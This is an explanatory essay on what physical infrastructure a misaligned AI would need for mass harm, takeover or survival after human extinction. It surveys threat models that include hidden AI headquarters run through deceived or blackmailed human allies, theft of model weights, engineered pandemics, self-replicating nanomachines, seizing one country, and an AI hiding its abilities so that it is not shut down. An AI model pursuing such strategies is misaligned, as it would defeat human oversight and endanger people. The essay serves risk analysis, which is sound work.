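# Does a Misaligned AI Need an Industrial Robotics Base, and How Large Would It Have to Be?

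## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on computer chips, and the chips behind the largest systems sit in data centres, big buildings filled with servers. People supply those buildings with electricity, cool them, replace the parts that fail and make the next chips. Some researchers think future AI systems could act against human interests, in scenarios ranging from attacks that kill many people to human extinction. The dependence on people complicates the more extreme scenarios, because an AI that killed the staff of the power stations would soon lose its own electricity. So anyone who describes an AI catastrophe has to explain what the system would need to control in the physical world before it could harm, overpower or outlive people. Answers range from a group of persuaded accomplices to millions of robots able to run mines, chip plants and power grids without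 human help.

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone tomorrow would probably also be killing itself. Power plants need people to operate them and to keep making spare parts. The group estimates that the graphics processors (GPUs) that run AI models last about five to seven years, so even an AI with a guaranteed power supply would run down as its chips failed, unless somebody or something made new ones. AI Impacts concedes that this would deter only an AI with long-term goals. An AI without them would have no reason to avoid dying along with its victims, though it would also have less reason to seek power.

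A stronger form of the argument appears in public debate. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains of steps. One speaker argues that AI cannot maintain itself without human infrastructure, and that superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) will arrive before AI becomes robust enough to do so. The speaker concludes that a collapse of civilisation would destroy the AI but leave some humans alive. Even if every step is correct, this conclusion addresses only the danger of human extinction, because an AI that could not outlive humanity might still kill a great many people or govern them.

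### Three outcomes

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) say in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent loss of human influence each need a separate argument, because evidence that AI could cause severe disruption is not evidence that nobody would survive it. These categories describe what happens to people, but the machinery an AI would need depends just as much on what happens to the AI afterwards.

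Mass harm means death or destruction on a large scale, from which society may well recover. The AI does not need to last, because the harm would still have happened even if its operators shut it down within days.

Takeover means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains power over humanity that people cannot reverse. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, used the word "defeat" for something close to this, in which AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. People may survive a takeover, and an AI would have a practical reason to let them, since they can keep running the power stations. Takeover could also happen quietly. Sienicki and Sienicki describe people permanently losing influence through gradual delegation while remaining materially prosperous. Either way, somebody has to keep the electricity on every day, and the people who do so must be unable or unwilling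 to turn it off.

The most demanding case is one in which the AI survives human extinction, because machines would then have to do every job that people now do for it. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI risk at the evaluation organisation METR, calls an AI population that could survive without people "self-sufficient".

| Outcome | People afterwards | The AI afterwards | Physical means it would need |
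|---|---|---|---|
| Mass harm | Many dead; society may recover | May lose its servers within days | Existing machines, or cooperating people |
| Takeover with people alive | Alive, but unable to reverse the AI's power | Depends on human labour | Cooperating people, willing or coerced, who keep existing industry going |
| Extinction with the AI surviving | None | Maintains and copies itself without help | A complete industrial base that machines can run alone |

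The table does not cover an AI that kills everyone and perishes too. The essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* treats both this and ruling by enslaving people as possible without robots. It holds that only an AI that wants to rule a world without people needs robotic infrastructure.

In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, gives a reason to doubt the first of those claims. His team asked whether an AI could cause extinction through nuclear war, engineered pathogens or climate change, and repeatedly found that some people would survive. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI trying to cause extinction would therefore have to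 keep acting after society began to collapse, and the team listed the ability to operate without human support as one of four requirements for causing extinction. If that is right, even a suicidal AI needs some machinery that works unattended. However, it would need that machinery only until the last survivors were dead, which is much easier to achieve than making new chips for ever.

### What an AI could act through

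A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. The definition does not include hatred or consciousness, and Sienicki and Sienicki regard both as unnecessary. A system can do damage while pursuing exactly the objective it was given if that objective leaves out something important. An AI told to keep a factory at full output, with no instructions about safety, may find that disabling an alarm helps. Misalignment alone does no damage outside the computer, and limited permissions and competent supervisors may contain the problem.

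To have a physical effect, a signal from a computer has to reach an actuator, which is any device that turns a signal into movement, such as a motor, robot arm or valve. If operators can open a valve in a water-treatment works over a network, an intruder may be able to open it too, without using a robot. This partly answers the common objection that AI has no body. Sienicki and Sienicki treat a robotic body as one channel of influence among several, alongside software interfaces, communication networks, organisations and human operators. They add that experiments in which language models use software tools do not establish that those models could reliably run critical infrastructure.

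Human operators are the most versatile of these channels. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Cotra and Lee discuss workers who wear cameras and earpieces while an AI tells them what to do with their hands. Such AI-directed human labour would let a system use workers' dexterity without relying on their expertise. The mechanical counterpart is teleoperation, in which a person or an AI controls a machine from a distance.

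The word "robot" covers machines with very different uses. The International Federation of Robotics' *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing to Explore New Pathways* defines an industrial robot as an automatically controlled, reprogrammable manipulator that moves along three or more axes, and the main world statistics use this definition. Most industrial robots are arms that stand in one spot on a factory floor and weld, paint or move whatever comes within reach. A humanoid robot has roughly human shape and reach, so it can in principle use the same stairs, door handles and tools as people.

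Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who debated Cotra, points out that for most tasks a simpler fixed robot is cheaper, tougher and easier to repair than a humanoid. It can do perhaps 90 per cent of the job, as long as a human brings it the parts. A working humanoid could fetch the parts as well. Factories full of fixed arms might therefore produce enormous quantities of goods and still stop if the people left permanently.

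Drones can carry cameras, crop sprays or packages. Driverless vehicles can move people and freight by road, but usually need someone else to unload them. Both could do a lot of damage in the wrong hands, though they are poor substitutes for a maintenance worker. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) groups them with household and business robots as the "arms and legs of a cyber-physical body", and observes that millions of these machines are already in use. That makes sense for a paper about what an attacker could do by hijacking them. But the total is a bad guide to whether an AI could do without people, because it includes machines such as delivery drones, which could not rebuild a power station in any number.

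### One chip and the industry behind it

An industrial base is the mines, factories, power plants and transport that production depends on, and the workers or robots that keep them running. Tracing a single AI chip from its raw materials to the data centre gives an idea of how much that includes.

The silicon in the chip itself starts as ordinary quartz, one of the most common minerals in the Earth's crust. Smelters turn the quartz into silicon metal, 87 per cent of which is made in China, according to the economist Piyush Akimitsu (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence*. Chemical plants then purify the metal. According to the American Ceramic Society, manufacturers melt the purified silicon in a quartz crucible at more than 1,400°C, dip in a seed crystal and slowly pull it up while it rotates. A solid cylinder called an ingot forms beneath the seed.

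The high-purity quartz used in this step goes mostly into the crucible that holds the melt. Cotra's sketch of a robot-run supply chain instead has the robots making wafers out of this quartz, from specialised mines. The crucible has to be extremely pure because impurities would leach into the melt, and manufacturers can use each one only once. Spruce Pine, a district in North Carolina, supplies roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the world's high-purity quartz for these crucibles. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, finds no economic substitute for such quartz in most of its applications. In 2025 China announced deposits of more than 35 million tons, but the first tests reached a purity of 99.995 to 99.998 per cent, against more than 99.999 per cent for Spruce Pine quartz.

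Manufacturers slice the ingot into thin discs, or wafers, and five firms supply about 90 per cent of them. The wafers go to a fabrication plant, or fab, which builds up the circuits layer by layer. Lithography machines project the circuit pattern onto a light-sensitive coating. The most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only ASML of the Netherlands makes. Other machines deposit material, etch it, clean the wafer and inspect the result. Marciniak (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, cites an OECD finding that making semiconductors can take more than a thousand process steps and, for some circuits, as many as 500 specialised chemicals. If a fab lacks one essential type of machine, the others are of little use. It also needs spare parts, service engineers and continual adjustment. Taiwan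 has about 92 per cent of the capacity for the most advanced processors.

To run a large AI model, a finished processor needs fast memory right beside it, and a packaging plant has to join the two. Three companies make this memory (SK hynix, Samsung and Micron), and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging. Other factories mount the packages on boards and the boards in server racks. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) describes this stretch of the supply chain as much harder to trace, because it has so many components and its suppliers are spread across Asia, the United States and countries near the data centres, such as Mexico.

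The servers also need power. Marciniak cites an International Energy Agency estimate that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 for all purposes, not only AI, or around 1.5 per cent of world consumption. Generating and delivering electricity requires a second supply chain to extract fuel or build wind turbines, solar panels and batteries, and to mine and refine copper. This supply chain grows slowly. Akimitsu reports that in the United States a typical new generator waits about five years for a grid connection, and a new transmission line can take four to eight years to build. Some of that delay is administrative, and an AI could skip it if there were no humans left to consult, but it would still have to find the copper and put up the pylons.

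Market shares like these show where the loss of one supplier would stop everything downstream, but not how many workers or robots each step requires. An AI that wanted only to survive might not need the best chips. If it used older designs, it could do without extreme ultraviolet machines and perhaps advanced packaging, but it would still need smelters, wafer plants, chemical works and power stations.

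### Four views

Writers disagree about how much of this an AI would have to control, and when. Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes that AIs could defeat humanity by recruiting human allies, making money and operating machines that people have already built. Cotra thinks an AI would have to replace human workers along its whole supply chain before it could do without them, even if it managed to take power earlier. Lee expects physical work to hold AI back for decades, however intelligent it becomes. Others expect people to build the robot economy themselves because it is profitable. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, describes a scenario in which robots openly join the workforce in 2030 and quickly overtake humans at almost every remaining job.

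## The view that an AI could take power using people and existing machines

The world already has billions of people who can do physical work, and a great deal of machinery for them to use. An AI that could pay, deceive or threaten enough of them would not need its own robots, at least at first. Holden Karnofsky argues this about AIs roughly as capable as skilled professionals, which would win through their numbers and money. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues it about an AI far smarter than any person, which would need people to do physical work only briefly.

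### Numbers, money and a safe place for servers

In his 2022 argument, Karnofsky considered whether AIs would win if they turned against humanity, leaving aside why they might do so. He assumed the AIs could do what a person can do when working remotely from a computer, but not that they were superintelligent.

Karnofsky begins by estimating how many such AIs there would be. Training a model takes far more computing than running it afterwards. Using figures based on an earlier report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that a human-level model would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations per second to run. The computing used for training could therefore run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or roughly 300 million years. This means the computers that trained the model could run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. If each copy needed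 ten times as much computing, which is closer to Cotra's central figure, there would be 30 million. The estimate also assumes that somebody can still afford the computers after training, which seems likely if each copy can earn a professional's salary.

The copies could then make money as software engineers, scientists or financial traders, and spend it on more hardware and on research into running more copies per chip. Karnofsky thinks the copies' combined output could eventually match or exceed everything people produce.

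People could respond by switching off the servers, and Karnofsky accepts that this would make things harder for the AIs. The AIs would want what he calls an "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and equipment without interference. Human allies, won over by promises, lies or blackmail, could buy the land and rent the servers in their own names, so that the authorities would see only a human business. AIs working inside a large company could instead exploit security holes to use its data centre for their own purposes while appearing to do their jobs. If AIs already operated much of the military's equipment, they might simply defend a piece of territory, or strike a deal with a government.

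Once secure, the headquarters would pay for its own expansion. It would recruit more people, develop weapons and buy equipment until attacking it seemed likely to bring unacceptable losses, which is what protects many fairly small countries today. Outsiders would notice an organisation gathering resources and behaving badly, but might not realise how far it had got. In the last stage, AIs elsewhere would join in, including some that people were relying on for their defence.

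Limiting the number of AIs might not prevent such a takeover. If governments confined human-level AI to a small share of the world's computers, the rest would become what the researcher Carl Shulman calls "dry tinder". One escaped AI could break into a few servers, copy itself and find people to rent more servers for it. From outside, the operation might look like a small trading firm.

In Karnofsky's account, the headquarters might build factories to make drones, or persuade people to manufacture robots with hidden back doors. But human workers and ordinary suppliers would provide the first of these machines, so the argument, if it succeeds, shows that an AI could begin a takeover without any robots. It might even finish one without them, by disabling or taking control of other people's weapons. Karnofsky's AIs also need not be self-sufficient, in the sense that Cotra and Lee debate, because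 most people are still alive and working throughout.

### Machinery that grows itself

Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published his version in the same year. The essay *One Does Not Simply Replace the Humans* disputes it and quotes its main claim, that a powerful enough mind with a moderately good channel to the outside world could easily reach "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In Yudkowsky's example, the AI emails genetic sequences to a company that makes proteins to order. It then pays or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is involved to mix the proteins. The proteins form a microscopic factory that builds better machinery, which copies itself using sunlight and common elements from the air.

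If this worked, it would almost eliminate the need for a robot base. Machines that could grow from air and sunlight would need none of the mines, smelters and chemical works behind today's chips, and they would multiply without a robot factory. Human help would be needed for no more than an afternoon. The project would also be easier to hide. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* gives this as one reason writers bring in nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules), because people would see a conventional robot industry going up and attack it before it was finished.

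Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, develop the idea on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* points to biology as proof that such factories can exist. Algae are solar-powered, about a thousandth of a millimetre wide, and can double their population in less than a day. In algae, as in all living cells, structures called ribosomes follow genetic instructions to assemble proteins, and some proteins help to make other materials, such as wood or bone. An intelligent designer might use proteins to make the first tools, then use those tools to position atoms directly and build with materials as strong as diamond. They draw on *Nanosystems*, a 1992 book by the engineer Eric Drexler, and say that machines like those it describes could double in number every hour. *The Industrial Explosion* also predicts that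 very small machines will eventually copy themselves, but in days or weeks.

Algae show that a tiny self-copying factory is possible, but they only make more algae. An AI also needs something to run on, and *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* argues that its computations could not move into living matter. To do without the existing chip industry, the AI would need molecular machines that could make computers and power supplies, and nobody has built such machines.

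### Designing it without years of tests

Yudkowsky and Soares's "best guess" is that a superintelligence could work out this technology without a very long period of testing. Their argument depends heavily on that guess. If the AI needed ten years of laboratory work, it would also need laboratories, suppliers and technicians for that time, and its position would look much more like that of Karnofsky's AIs.

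*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, also on the book's website, accepts that fast thinking does not speed up everything else. It gives the example of a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the shopping still takes an hour, so the whole trip is only two and a half times as fast. The article then argues that a clever enough AI could also reduce the time spent on experiments. The AI might find the answer in existing data, or replace one slow test with many quick ones run in parallel. It could use its first experiments to build faster equipment. Where it remained unsure, it could design a device that would work whichever of its ten best guesses was true, though this helps only if the truth is among the ten.

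One historical example used to support this view is the Human Genome Project, which finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule and $300 million under its $3 billion budget. Researchers mapped most of the genome in the last two years, after improving their methods and equipment. This shows that intelligent people can find and remove a bottleneck, but the saving was only about 13 per cent of the scheduled time. The project's goal was also clear from the start, whereas a molecular factory would still have to be invented.

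*Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligence* argues that simulation probably could not replace the missing experiments, and that an AI is exceedingly unlikely to be able to simulate a complex nanomachine outright. Scientists still model many complex physical systems by fitting equations to measurements, because they cannot derive the behaviour from basic laws. Using existing biology would avoid some of the design work, but the AI would still have to get its tiny machines to work together usefully. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Kraus (2025) grants that the methods they describe could produce very large speed-ups, but thinks that inventing microscopic self-copying factories might remain difficult, especially for an AI only moderately better than humans.

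In the book's story, an AI called Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, when its training ends. But a proof needs no laboratory, so this ability is little evidence of how many experiments an AI would need to build a new kind of machine.

Yudkowsky and Soares say that molecular machinery is inessential to their book's argument and that they deliberately wrote a takeover that does not assume it. In Kraus's outline, Sable steals a copy of its own weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), runs that copy unmonitored, gains access to biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. It becomes superintelligent and invents microscopic factories only later. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to work first through people they have paid or blackmailed, and to get control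 of complex machinery and robots later. In this account, the early part of a takeover is much as Karnofsky imagined it.

Yudkowsky and Soares meant the story as an illustration. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario, and wanted to convey how many options an escaped AI would have. Kraus replies that Sable's victims are too passive, since its makers do no real safety testing and nobody suspects an AI during a plague that lasts for years. He also points out that people could make each obstacle Sable overcomes harder, for example by tightening security at AI companies and biological laboratories.

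### AI agents as employers

Both arguments depend on an AI obtaining money and then getting people to do things. There is some evidence on each step, but it comes from systems with much more limited goals.

At least one AI has raised money easily. AI Frontiers reports that Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, asked its followers for funds to hire a server. By September 2025 it held more than $50 million in donated cryptocurrency, enough to rent a great many servers. But Truth Terminal was a public curiosity whose donors knew what they were supporting, so an AI that had to hide would need another source of income.

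The best-documented case of AI hiring people is RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026 so that AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) could pay people to do things for them. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, argues that an agent which hires people gains all their physical abilities, including driving, moving objects and meeting others face to face. The jobs the paper found on the site were more modest, such as taking a photograph, tasting a food product, attending a meeting or surveying the quality of a high school in Haiti.

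Two weeks after the launch, the site reported 539,000 registered workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined the 303 job listings public on 20 February. Software had posted 99 of them (32.7 per cent) through channels intended for automated use, but a person can use the same channels, so an AI did not necessarily decide to post them. The researchers could not rule out a human operator even for the two accounts that most suggested an AI acting on its own: "Clawdia", which wanted an urgent delivery, and "Cursor Agent", which was handing out parts of a larger task. Workers would have found it even harder to tell, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all of those using the automated channels.

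The site's 303 listings, with a median price of $25, drew 50,953 applications for 12,049 places, but Mehta and Deshkumar's breakdown accounts for only 295 filled places. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no worker hired. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, did it and sent in a screenshot, but nobody accepted the application or paid.

The journalist Reece Rogers, writing for WIRED magazine, had a similar experience when he offered himself for hire on the site and made nothing in two days. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* reports that he asked for only $5 an hour, but no agent contacted him. He applied to listen to a podcast and post about it for $10, and got no reply. An agent called Adi then offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to the AI company Anthropic on behalf of a start-up.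 When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours and also emailed him. Wilkins's *Boss Moves* describes the last job, putting up Valentine's Day flyers, which fell through and turned out to be another advertising campaign for AI.

By the end of May the site had grown, but it was not clearly working better. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, collected 981 listings and kept the 779 that asked a person to carry out a task. Of these, 48.5 per cent required some physical action, and 37.1 per cent asked for a photograph as proof, which is one way for an employer who isn't present to check the work. Only 72 listings came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, and these accounts used just 20 different names. More than half of the 779 had been cancelled. YeckehZaare also searched two rival sites and found one listing on the first and none on the second.

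RentAHuman therefore supports one part of Karnofsky's argument, that plenty of people will apply for small jobs from a stranger who may be software, but it gives little support to the rest. It lacked an employer able to choose workers, communicate with them sensibly and pay them. Better agents could presumably fix that, and a failed flower delivery in February 2026 is poor evidence about what future agents will manage. But guarding an illegal data centre for several years is very different from putting up flyers, and nobody has shown that an AI could find people to do it.

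### Could people simply stop working?

A worker who discovers the purpose of a job can walk out or call the police, and this becomes more likely the longer a plan lasts and the more people it involves. An AI could hide behind a human front man, but the front man would then have the staff's loyalty and legal title to the property, and might keep both. Governments can also freeze bank accounts. An AI that openly held territory would avoid some of these problems but would face blockade and sanctions.

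The AI's electricity supply is an even more direct weakness. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios* observes that an AI, unlike people, needs electricity constantly. An AI running in a few data centres is exposed to power cuts, sabotage, air strikes and any shutdown codes its makers built in. Several hidden sites would be safer than one, but each would need its own electricity, cooling and maintenance staff.

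Critics have objected that takeover stories skip logistics of this kind. Kraus argues that intelligence is not the same as power, and that a hostile AI might have to deal with billions of other capable AI agents as well as billions of people. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humans would not know how to keep those agents on their side, and that the agents might cooperate with one another instead. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step in such a scenario needs its own evidence. By that standard, some steps in Karnofsky's argument are better supported than others. The arithmetic on the number of copies is explicit, and Truth Terminal is at least an example of an AI raising money. There is much less evidence for the step from a rented building to a force that governments dare not attack. Even states that can work in the open are slow to make new weapons. The F-35 fighter, for example, took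 about fifteen years to get from initial design to production at scale.

These obstacles affect whether an AI would attempt a takeover. If takeover were easy and almost certain to succeed, an AI with only a slight preference for power might try it. If success depended on thousands of employees staying quiet, the AI would have to consider what would happen to it if it failed, and might do better by continuing to cooperate.

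The usual reply is that rulers have always depended on workers without being controlled by them. Peasants could in theory have starved any king, but one peasant who refused to work could be punished and replaced, and a general refusal required thousands of people to trust each other and act together. An AI could make that harder by watching their messages, paying informers and favouring those who stayed loyal. One reader of *The AI Apocalypse Myth*, an essay that describes AIs and humans as symbiotic, made the related point that humans depend on animals too, and the result is that most animals are livestock.

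The reply does show that people can be needed without being in charge. The comparison with livestock is weak, though, because cattle cannot plan a strike or cut the power. The comparison with kings is better, but kings relied on human soldiers and police to enforce their orders, and many fell when those men changed sides. An AI without robots would also need human enforcers, unless it had seized enough armed machines to replace them. It would also have less time to deal with a revolt. A king with a full granary could outlast a strike for months, but a data centre that loses its power has only its batteries and the fuel on site.

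But cutting the power would also harm people. The same grid supplies hospitals and water pumps, and by then businesses and governments might depend on the AI's services. People might also see no reason to resist, and so never use the leverage they have over the AI. In Live Science's *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, the writer Gregory Stock argues that a superintelligence would not need to enslave humans, because they already serve it so well.

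An AI that ruled this way would have to keep its workforce alive because, as AI Impacts argues, killing the workers without a secure supply chain would risk destroying the AI as well. Yudkowsky's molecular machines would remove that constraint if they could be built quickly. Without them, even an AI that had defeated every army would need technicians to keep working.

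## The view that an AI must replace human workers before it could do without them

If an AI has to keep its technicians alive, human extinction could come only late, once machines had taken over all the work of keeping AI running. In steps, the argument from AI Impacts runs roughly as follows:

Premise 1: An AI with long-term goals can pursue them only while it keeps running.

Premise 2: It will stop running within a few years unless someone maintains its power supply and replaces its chips.

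Premise 3: Until machines can do this work, killing everyone would leave nobody to do it.

Conclusion: Such an AI will not kill everyone until it controls machines that can do the work.

AI Impacts argues that even a very capable AI would be risking its future on skills it had never tried if it expected to work out how to run a chip plant after people had gone. Good robot hands would not be enough, because most people have excellent hands and still cannot make a processor. A cautious AI would therefore want to practise first, and people would find that easier to detect than a hidden goal, because an AI can lie about what it wants but would struggle to hide a working chip industry.

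### Cotra's milestone

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) turned the conclusion into something people could forecast. It defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". The definition depends on what is already in place, so if AIs could run every power station but people still did the repairs, the AIs would not yet be self-sufficient.

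At first, the AIs might need only better software to make more copies of themselves, because more copies would then fit on the same chips. Those gains would run out, and robots would then have to make more chips and build more power stations. Over longer periods, the AIs would need substitutes for materials that ran short, ways of coping with their own heat and pollution, and protection against rare events such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks meeting these needs would eventually take them well beyond present human science.

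This is stricter than the argument requires. An AI that kept a fixed number of copies running for a thousand years would still have outlived humanity.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed every human in early 2036, AIs could probably carry on for centuries. Timothy B. Lee, when he debated her, gave a median of 50 years. Much of her forecast depends on fast adoption. She expects AI companies, chip plants and their equipment suppliers to automate themselves as soon as they can, and doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay them by more than a couple of years. AI companies are lightly regulated and keen on new technology, and they could take over the work of slower suppliers, though this argument is more persuasive for chip design than for copper mining.

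Cotra also warns that AIs could be dangerous before they are self-sufficient. They might take over the world and keep control while people still did essential physical work, so she thinks safety measures should not wait for self-sufficiency. AIs might also become self-sufficient by manipulating or coercing people into building what they needed. In her debate with Lee, she called self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and suggested tracking how many people AI still needs, and whether those people need expertise or could just follow instructions. Once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors might be enough to keep an AI going.

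There may be no way to tell exactly when AI becomes self-sufficient. Cotra expects a period in which robots do most of the work, people still do odd jobs, and it is unclear how hard those people would be to replace. An AI might not know either unless it had tested itself thoroughly.

### Could it kill first and build later?

The premises leave open how much of the industrial base an AI would need on its first day without human workers. Its processors would last for several years, so it could put off making new ones. It would also need much less electricity than the world uses now, because homes, hospitals and most factories would no longer use any. Solar panels and hydroelectric dams could supply a few data centres for some time with little attention, although a sudden collapse in demand might knock other power stations offline. So an AI might begin with enough robots to look after a few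 sites, and build the rest of the industrial base before its processors failed.

Attacking before its robots were ready would be a gamble, and whether an AI took it would depend on how dangerous it was to wait. Suppose an AI thought there was a 60 per cent chance that people would shut it down, or replace it with a rival, before the robots were ready. Waiting would give it at best a 40 per cent chance of survival, so it would do better to attack early if it thought its chance of rebuilding afterwards was above 40 per cent. The argument from dependence is therefore weakest for an AI that expects to be switched off soon, while one that felt secure could wait until its machines were finished.

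### When keeping people stops paying

Being able to survive without people is also different from being better off without them. Later in 2026, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra set out three stages of automation that help separate the two. She defines each stage by what would happen to an industry's output if everyone working in it disappeared.

If people left farming today, output would fall by 100 per cent, because tractors do not plough by themselves. Cotra calls the first point at which machines alone could produce anything at all "adequacy". "Parity" comes when losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", output would go up if the people left. Chess has already reached this stage, since a human partner can only make a strong program play worse.

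Cotra applies these stages to AI research and to AI production, meaning the whole industry that makes and powers AI systems. She thought research was very close to adequacy, or might already have reached it, and would reach parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs could learn physical skills from far less data than current systems need. The remaining work would mainly be to make enough actuators and put AIs in charge of them, though people who expect physical work to be slow would say that this is most of the job.

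Supremacy in AI production requires far more than bare self-sufficiency. AIs that reached it would have such a wide range of skills that Cotra expects them to beat people at any physical task with a measurable result, whether mining ore, launching a rocket or blowing something up. She thinks every country would by then rely on fully automated armed forces, and that AIs could easily take over if they wanted to.

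If its robotics base were barely adequate, an AI that killed everyone would survive but lose nearly all its production. A patient AI that wanted to get a lot done might therefore tolerate people long after it could manage without them. Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, develops this idea for a superintelligence that gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc.

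Even if nobody can punish such an AI or escape from it, taking everything would leave people with less for it to take next year. Thompson compares a far-sighted AI to an autocrat who expects to rule for a long time and so takes only part of what his subjects produce. People could also refuse to produce more than they needed to live on. Since the AI cannot steal goods that nobody has made, it might do better to pay for them in advance. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish the AI nor flee to a rival one, and the AI is also short-sighted.

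An AI's patience would protect people only as long as their work was worth more to it than the resources they used. That would stop being true once machines could produce more than people from the same land, electricity and metal. A patient AI would have good reason to invest in reaching that point, so its patience would eventually work against people.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates the point at which that change happens, using a model in which people and an AI divide a fixed stock of resources. The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it would keep without human help. If people get a share x that is enough to keep them working, the AI's output is proportional to 1 − x. If the AI keeps everything and people contribute nothing, its output is proportional to θ. An AI that cares nothing for people therefore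 gains from cooperating only if x is less than 1 − θ.

Let x̄ be the share people need in order to keep working, and x_h the share they need in order to be as well off as they were before AI. An arrangement that leaves both sides better off is possible only if

θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

For example, if both shares were 10 per cent, cooperation could benefit both sides until the AI could do 90 per cent as well on its own. The AI's general capability does not appear in the formula, because it multiplies the AI's output equally with and without people. A highly capable AI that could not repair a transformer would still have a reason to cooperate. Mohseni therefore recommends monitoring how much of AI's labour, chips and power still requires people, as well as how capable the systems are. In the model, a highly capable AI that people would halt has a reason to hide its abilities whenever it would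 lose little by doing so, whether or not it cares about people. It can deliberately fail a test, but it may find it harder to disguise who is working in the power stations.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) describes the same dependence as a limit on the size of the AI population. If only people can restore AI systems after failures, that population depends on those people surviving. A sufficiently autonomous AI population could keep growing while humanity declined.

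Even an AI's complete dependence on human workers would give people only limited protection. Mohseni finds that an AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give people little more than they needed to keep working, which could leave them worse off than before AI. Workers also have little leverage if the AI can get the same help from someone else. An AI that needed, say, fifty million people to run its industry, and to feed and care for one another, would have no practical reason to keep the other eight billion alive. So an argument that rules out early extinction may not rule out the killing of billions.

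An AI that could do without people might leave them alone, and Mohseni accepts this for an AI that can get what it wants without taking anything people have. But an AI with open-ended goals would probably want more land, energy and materials, and could outbid people for them without fighting. The United States lost most of its horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, even though nobody set out to eliminate them.

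### Taking one country first

An AI that built its own industry against people's wishes would need somewhere to put it. In *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, Alexey Turchin suggests that it could use a whole country. Turchin assumes that neither extreme superintelligence nor molecular machinery is possible, so that the scenario does not depend on two ideas many people find unlikely.

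The AI begins by taking power in one country. It might advise a politician who wins an election, run a system of electronic government or arrange a coup, and it would then rule through human puppets so that other countries would not notice. Turchin doubts that any nuclear force would put an AI in charge of its weapons, but an AI that controlled the government would acquire them anyway. Taking over every country would be harder, because a method that worked in North Korea might fail in a democracy and the AI would have to coordinate all the takeovers. Rival AIs might also take over other countries while it was busy with one.

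Next, robots would build more robots, probably underground. Some would be humanoid so that they could operate machinery built for people. Turchin considers chip plants the main difficulty and thinks this stage might take about a year. The robot base would have to grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy, with enough autonomous robots and secret data centres to survive any retaliation. The AI would then attack everyone else with biological weapons, nuclear weapons and swarms of drones.

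Turchin gives no calculation for either the year or the size, and together they make secrecy very implausible. A country building a second world economy would need vast amounts of copper, steel and specialised machinery, much of it from abroad, and its suppliers would notice the orders. Turchin concedes that the base could be difficult to hide and that the country would be most vulnerable to attack while building it.

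Turchin's figure also seems too large for survival alone. Much of the world economy feeds, houses, transports and treats people, and an AI living without them would need none of that. The figure makes more sense as a guess at what the AI would need to win a war against every other country at once. An AI that had already gained control of governments would not have to fight that war.

### Looking for a way to kill everyone

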